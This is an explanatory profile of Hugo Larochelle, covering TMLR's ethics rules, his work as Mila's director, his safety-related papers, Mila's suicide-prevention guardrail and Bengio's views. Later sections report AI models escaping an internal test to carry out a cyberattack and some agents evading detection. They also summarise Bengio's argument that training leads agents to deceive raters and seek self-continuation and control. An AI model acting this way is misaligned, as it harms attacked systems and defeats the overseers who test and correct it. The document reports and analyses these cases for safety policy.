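The editors have responded mainly by getting TMLR papers into the conferences. In 2024 ICLR began inviting researchers with Featured or Outstanding papers to present them, and it chose 75 TMLR papers for its 2025 meeting. In October 2025 TMLR joined a shared track at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which Larochelle helps oversee. *The NeurIPS/ICLR/ICML Journal-to-Conference Track*, by Engelhardt, Larochelle and Murray, sets out the rules. A paper qualifies if it has a Featured or Outstanding certification, or a new certification for work that the reviewers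 and action editor consider suitable for a conference. It is not reviewed again, and its authors can usually present a poster at one of the three conferences.

This gives authors the audience but only part of the credit, since the paper does not appear in the conference's proceedings. Places are also limited. ICLR and ICML each set aside 150 for 2026, while NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers to its main track in 2025. The track also brings back some of the judgment TMLR was set up to avoid, because reviewers now have to say which sound papers deserve a conference audience, though their answer does not affect whether TMLR publishes the paper.

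Larochelle was the last of the three founders to step down as editor-in-chief. On January 1, 2026, TMLR announced the end of his term and welcomed Laurent Charlin. According to Mila's *Impact Report 2024-2025*, Charlin had filled in as Mila's scientific director before Larochelle took that post. Larochelle now sits on TMLR's advisory board, and Bengio was a member of the board until the end of 2024.

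### Research that could do harm

TMLR requires a broader impact statement only when work "carries a significant risk of harm". The authors must then discuss the possible benefits and harms and how to reduce the harms. Its ethics guidelines list things to consider, including weapons, serious accidents, security holes, discrimination, lost livelihoods, surveillance, pollution and fraud. The list, which is not meant to be complete, does not mention people losing control of an AI system.

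If a reviewer or action editor is worried about a paper, the action editor checks whether the authors have dealt with the problem and can require a better statement before publication. Cases that need an ethics specialist, or that no statement could fix, go to the editors-in-chief, who can reject the paper on ethical grounds or retract it later. A submission is already public by the time reviewers see it and stays public if TMLR then rejects it, so only a rejection before review keeps a dangerous method off the site, and even then the authors can post it elsewhere.

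NeurIPS tried a broader rule in 2020, when it required an impact statement in every paper. Larochelle was the general chair that year (NeurIPS, 2020), but the program chairs, including Hadsell, announced the rule. Researchers with very theoretical work could write that the requirement did not apply. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that the conference did not reject papers for a poor statement alone. Reviewers could also flag ethical concerns, and 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to ethics advisers. NeurIPS rejected four of those and accepted seven on condition that the authors rewrote the statement or removed problematic data.

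Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, studied the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. About 10 percent of papers effectively opted out, as did 25 percent of theory papers. Statements averaged 169 words, and authors tended to write more about benefits than harms. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the language model that popularized few-shot prompting. Some authors thought carefully about the risks, but the study could not show whether writing a statement changed anyone's research. Prunkl and colleagues pointed out that authors write these statements after finishing the work, when it is too late to plan a safer project.

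In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist on which authors report, among other things, whether they have discussed possible harms. TMLR adapted its ethics guidelines from those of NeurIPS. Requiring statements only for risky work spares most authors a paragraph of boilerplate, but it leaves them to decide whether their work is risky, and the 2020 statements suggest that many would play down the danger.

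## What has he said and done about AI safety as Mila's scientific director?

Larochelle took over a job that Yoshua Bengio had given up to spend more time on AI safety. On March 28, 2025, Bengio moved from scientific director to a new position as Mila's founder and scientific advisor. He said in Mila's announcement (2025) that his research and other activities on AI safety took a great deal of time and were hard to combine with the director's administrative duties. He kept his seat on Mila's Scientific Council and still supervised dozens of students. In June he launched LawZero, a non-profit AI safety organization that, by its own account, began inside Mila.

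Laurent Charlin, a professor at the business school HEC Montréal, served as interim director until Larochelle took office on September 2, 2025. BetaKit's *New era at Mila as Hugo Larochelle named scientific director* dates the start of Charlin's term to May, but Mila's announcement gives March 28 as the effective date.

Mila's board and Scientific Council appointed a seven-member committee to choose the permanent director, which was to consider Mila's own professors first and outsiders only if necessary. Larochelle was an adjunct professor at the Université de Montréal who ran a Google lab, so he could have been considered at either stage, and Mila has not said which. In the appointment notice from Mila (2025), Valérie Pisano, the president and CEO, praised his scientific excellence and understanding of technology, and Bengio praised his rigor and creativity, but Mila did not present him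 as a safety specialist.

### What the director controls

Larochelle chairs the Scientific Council and sets the direction of Mila's research. According to Hemmadi, he also decides who can be affiliated with the institute, encourages its researchers to work together, helps with fundraising and advises on programs for startups. Pisano runs the organization.

A director who wanted more safety research could use his control over affiliation to admit more people who do it, which could change Mila a good deal over time. But that control gives him little influence over the researchers already there, because Mila's professors have their main jobs at universities and largely choose their own subjects. Larochelle described his role to BetaKit in similar terms: "I'm there to nudge [researchers] in interesting directions." He had managed a team of independent researchers at Google and expected to draw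 on that experience.

He also has commercial roles outside the institute. Mila's profile lists him as scientific lead at Adaption Labs and an adviser to two startups, Tiptree Systems and Prizmal. The profile gives no details of pay, shares or hours, and no rules for handling conflicts of interest, though Mila may have rules that the profile leaves out. A conflict could arise if someone from one of these companies applied to join Mila, or if one of the companies competed with a startup that Mila is helping. There is no evidence that he has favored any of them.

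### From "vigilant" to independent evaluators

When he started, Larochelle talked mostly about research and business. He told BetaKit that his priorities were to maintain the quality of Mila's research, help professors and students commercialize their work, and support new startups. He called himself "vigilant" about some aspects of AI, but thought the technology was ready for businesses to adopt widely and was excited that the federal government wanted to promote this. BetaKit did not report which aspects he meant, so it is unclear whether he was thinking of problems like chatbots inventing facts, the loss of human control that Bengio fears, or something else.

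He was more specific about research in November 2025, when he told Hemmadi that academics should work on problems that get less attention from industry, where many labs focus on building larger versions of the same kind of model. His examples were ways to train models with much less energy and systems that can learn continually. Current models mostly stop learning when their training ends. Continual learning would make them more useful but also harder to test, since a system could change after passing its tests. Hemmadi does not discuss that problem in the article.

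Larochelle also wanted more of what he calls "AI and x", projects that pair AI researchers with specialists in another field, such as medicine or ecology. In one such project, he has worked with Mélisande Teng, a doctoral student, and Etienne Laliberté, an ecologist at the Université de Montréal, to develop vision models that count trees and identify their species from drone footage. A buyer could use the models to check whether a forest planted to absorb carbon has the trees the project promised, in a business with a history of fraud concerns. Larochelle said that better monitoring could make such projects more credible and attract more money to them. Laliberté has since founded Rubisco AI to sell the technology, with help from Mila's entrepreneurship program.

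In the same interview he said he wanted to promote AI literacy and responsible adoption. He, Pisano and the board's chairman, Pierre Boivin, signed a message in Mila's 2024–2025 impact report that made a similar commitment to combine technical teaching with "critical reflection on AI's broader societal role". That month he was due to give the keynote at a symposium held by World Press Freedom Canada. The organization's announcement described safety measures against short- and long-term risks as part of Mila's duty, but did not attribute that description to him.

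In January 2026 Larochelle opened Mila's first conference on AI policy. According to Mila's account of the day, he said that scientists make claims that evidence could prove false, and that public policy should rest on the same search for factual truth. This fits the founding idea of TMLR, which judges papers mainly on whether the evidence supports their claims. His view is about how to make policy and leaves open which policies he would support. Other speakers that week were more concrete. Helen Hayes, a policy researcher at McGill, wanted the law to make companies design safety into their models and wanted an institution able to evaluate chatbots before the public uses them, according to BetaKit's *Mila researchers target “AI psychosis” amid concerns about chatbots’ mental health impact*.

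Security incidents in the summer of 2026 made AI safety harder to avoid as a subject. On July 16, Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack after escaping from an internal test, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #78*. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents.

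In September 2026, according to a podcast host's summary of an interview with him, Larochelle favored placing independent evaluators inside the large AI labs and developing ways to monitor autonomous agents. This is his most specific known position on the safety of advanced AI. Placing evaluators inside the labs fits the July incident, because the models escaped during internal testing, before an evaluator who sees a model only when it is ready for release would have been involved. How much evaluators could do would depend on who chose and paid them, and on whether they could stop a test or publish what they found.

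### Papers with a bearing on safety

Larochelle's recent research touches on safety more often than his interviews do. His Mila profile lists several relevant papers without dates, so he may have begun some at Google.

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* introduces REPO, a method for stopping language models from producing toxic text. The usual methods train a model to prefer harmless answers. This makes toxic answers less likely, but the model still represents the harmful material internally, and an attacker can bring it back with a clever prompt or a little extra training. REPO changes those internal representations. It takes toxic and harmless continuations of the same text and pushes the model's representation of the toxic one toward that of the harmless one, token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). In the group's tests, REPO withstood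 both kinds of attack in cases where existing methods failed, and the model kept its general abilities.

Another paper, *Low Compute Unlearning via Sparse Representations*, tests a method for removing knowledge from a trained model. The researchers used it to make image classifiers forget a chosen class of pictures. Across four datasets, it did at least as well as SCRUB, a leading alternative, and needed almost no extra computation. Forgetting a class of pictures is much simpler than making a language model forget, say, how to build a weapon, so the result is an early step toward that use.

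*BRIDGE* is about measuring what AI can do. One common measure is the length of the tasks a model can complete, in terms of how long they take a person. Timing people on every task is slow and expensive, so the researchers estimate difficulty from the models' own results. They use a formula from educational testing, where examiners have to work out the difficulty of questions and the ability of students from the same set of answers:

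P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. The researchers found that b rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs to do the task. So after timing people on some tasks, they can estimate human times for others from the models' scores alone.

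With this method they found that the length of tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every six months. At that rate, if today's models can manage two-hour tasks, next year's would manage eight-hour tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had already reported exponential growth in task length from direct timings. Forecasts like this can help regulators and evaluators prepare for more capable agents, but they don't predict whether those agents will behave well.

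### The AI Safety Studio

Most of the safety work that Mila has announced during Larochelle's term comes from its AI Safety Studio, which seems to predate him. University Affairs' *Mila aims to make chatbots safer* reports that Mila launched three studios, for safety, humanity and the climate, apparently in the summer of 2025. Simona Gandrabur, who leads the safety studio, joined Mila that summer. She told BetaKit that she had proposed turning its research toward the harm chatbots can do to users' mental health. Mila launched the studio publicly on October 10, about five weeks after Larochelle took office, with money from the federal AI safety institute. Mila's announcement (2025) quotes Gandrabur and does not mention Larochelle.

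The studio builds guardrails, which are separate programs that check a chatbot's conversations from outside. A guardrail can read a user's message before it reaches the chatbot and the reply before the user sees it. If it detects danger, it can block the reply, rewrite it or direct the user to help. Gandrabur favors outside filters because the safety training inside a chatbot tends to wear off during long and intensive use.

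In March 2026 Mila held a week-long hackathon on chatbots and young people's mental health with Bell Canada, the computing company Buzz HPC and the helpline Kids Help Phone, according to Mila (2026). In late May Mila signed a partnership with Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), a non-profit that develops free safety software. They plan to focus first on young people and later on detecting violent extremism and child sexual exploitation. Pisano spoke for the institute in the announcement, saying that safety should not depend on a few large companies "making trade-offs behind closed doors" (Mila, 2026).

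The partnership's first product came out in beta on July 9, 2026. ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail* describes a small language model that labels chatbot replies according to whether they encourage suicide or self-harm or give instructions for suicide. The model can run on an ordinary processor fast enough to check replies during a live conversation. Developers can make it stricter, which catches more dangerous replies but also flags more harmless ones. Anyone can download it under an open license, along with the prompts used to generate its artificial training data.

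ROOST and Mila reported two early tests. On 1,200 artificial examples that the model had not seen in training, it scored an F1 of 0.99. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged replies that really are dangerous, with recall, the share of dangerous replies that the model flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect score is 1. On a smaller, handwritten set of indirect and coded cases, recall was about 0.89, so the model missed roughly one dangerous reply in nine. The second result is probably the better guide to real use, because people in distress often speak indirectly. The artificial test examples may also be closer to the artificial training data than real conversations are. ROOST acknowledges that the team still has to make sure the dataset works on real chatbot output.

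False alarms may be a bigger problem than the F1 score suggests. If one reply in 10,000 were dangerous and the guardrail wrongly flagged 1 percent of the safe ones, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every dangerous reply. The studio plans to track both false alarms and correct detections when it reviews the project after a year.

The beta version also judges each reply separately, so it cannot track how a conversation drifts. Gandrabur has said that users often talk to a chatbot for months before anything goes wrong, and that her team's biggest difficulty is finding real data on this drift. Mila and ROOST plan later versions that will analyze longer conversations and users' messages. In its release, Mila (2026) warns that the tool does not replace crisis support, professional care or human review.

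Mila also began a partnership with Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, during Larochelle's term, on March 26, 2026. They aim to develop open-source AI that governments, companies and individuals can use without depending on a few closed systems. The first project includes private memory for AI agents, which would let an agent keep information about its user without exposing it to others. Mila's announcement (2026) describes plans but no finished software. The partnership suits a director who left Google partly because it had become less open. However, Pisano again spoke for Mila, and the announcement does not credit Larochelle with any part in arranging the partnership.

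### Larochelle and Bengio

Bengio has been far more explicit about the dangers. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, an essay of September 11, 2026, he argued that the recent incidents follow from how companies train their models. A model first learns to imitate human writing, and because people write in pursuit of their goals, it picks up patterns of goal-seeking behavior. Companies then train it by trial and error, rewarding it for solving problems, completing tasks and pleasing the people who rate its answers. Raters can be flattered or deceived, so a model can score well without being honest. Staying in operation and gaining control also help with almost any goal, so a model trained to reach goals may seek both even though nobody asked it to. Bengio expects such behavior to become more serious as models get better at finding ways to reach their goals, unless developers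 change the principles of training.

LawZero is Bengio's attempt at a different approach. It aims to build AI that does not act as an agent and could help with scientific discovery or oversee AI agents. He has become more hopeful, and in January 2026 he told Goldman (2026) of Fortune that his new research had changed his outlook on AI safety "by a big margin". In his September essay he still warned of the risks, but he also argued that better governance and a different way of training AI could correct the problem.

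Larochelle and Bengio seem to agree that someone other than the developer should check advanced AI, and that autonomous agents need monitoring. But Larochelle has spoken more about using AI, and Bengio more about the risk of losing control of it. The measures the podcast host attributes to Larochelle also would not change how today's agents are trained. If Bengio is right about why agents cheat, monitoring may work less well as they improve, since an agent that gains by cheating also gains by hiding it. Some of the agents in the recent incidents had tried to evade detection. Larochelle could accept all of this and still want monitoring, because labs could introduce it before anyone has perfected a safer way to train agents.

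Neither BetaKit nor Hemmadi reports Larochelle's views on human extinction, on a ban or pause in AI development, or on LawZero's research. When Larochelle was appointed, Bengio wrote warmly of their more than 20 years of collaboration, but their work together on deep learning does not show that they agree about its risks. Bengio speaks to governments more often. He testified to a Canadian Senate committee on March 12, 2026 (Senate of Canada, 2026), and comparable testimony by Larochelle is hard to find. Larochelle had told Hemmadi "I'll go where I'm invited" about interviews and advising policymakers.

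Open letters add little to what is known about Larochelle's position on AI safety. Bengio signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as did Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, where Larochelle then worked. In October 2025, weeks after Larochelle became director, Bengio joined a call to ban the development of superintelligence until it is reliably safe and controllable (Fortune, 2025).

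On October 13, 2026, Bengio and Hinton signed a letter about the escapes from testing. The signatories asked developers to initially keep models capable of cyberattacks isolated from outside networks, under independent oversight. They also proposed an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, with the register eventually made public. Agence France-Presse (2026) counted about 225 signatories from 21 countries. Two hours later, Reuters (2026), in *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, reported around 400 from 34 countries, so the lower figure was probably an early count. Nearly 70 were Canadians, according to Riehl (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*.

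The press coverage names only a handful of the signatories, and Larochelle is not one of them. Even if he did not sign, that would not show that he disagreed. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign, and he has said publicly that he thinks the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. According to the podcast host, Larochelle supports independent evaluators, a position closer than LeCun's to the letter's demand for independent oversight.
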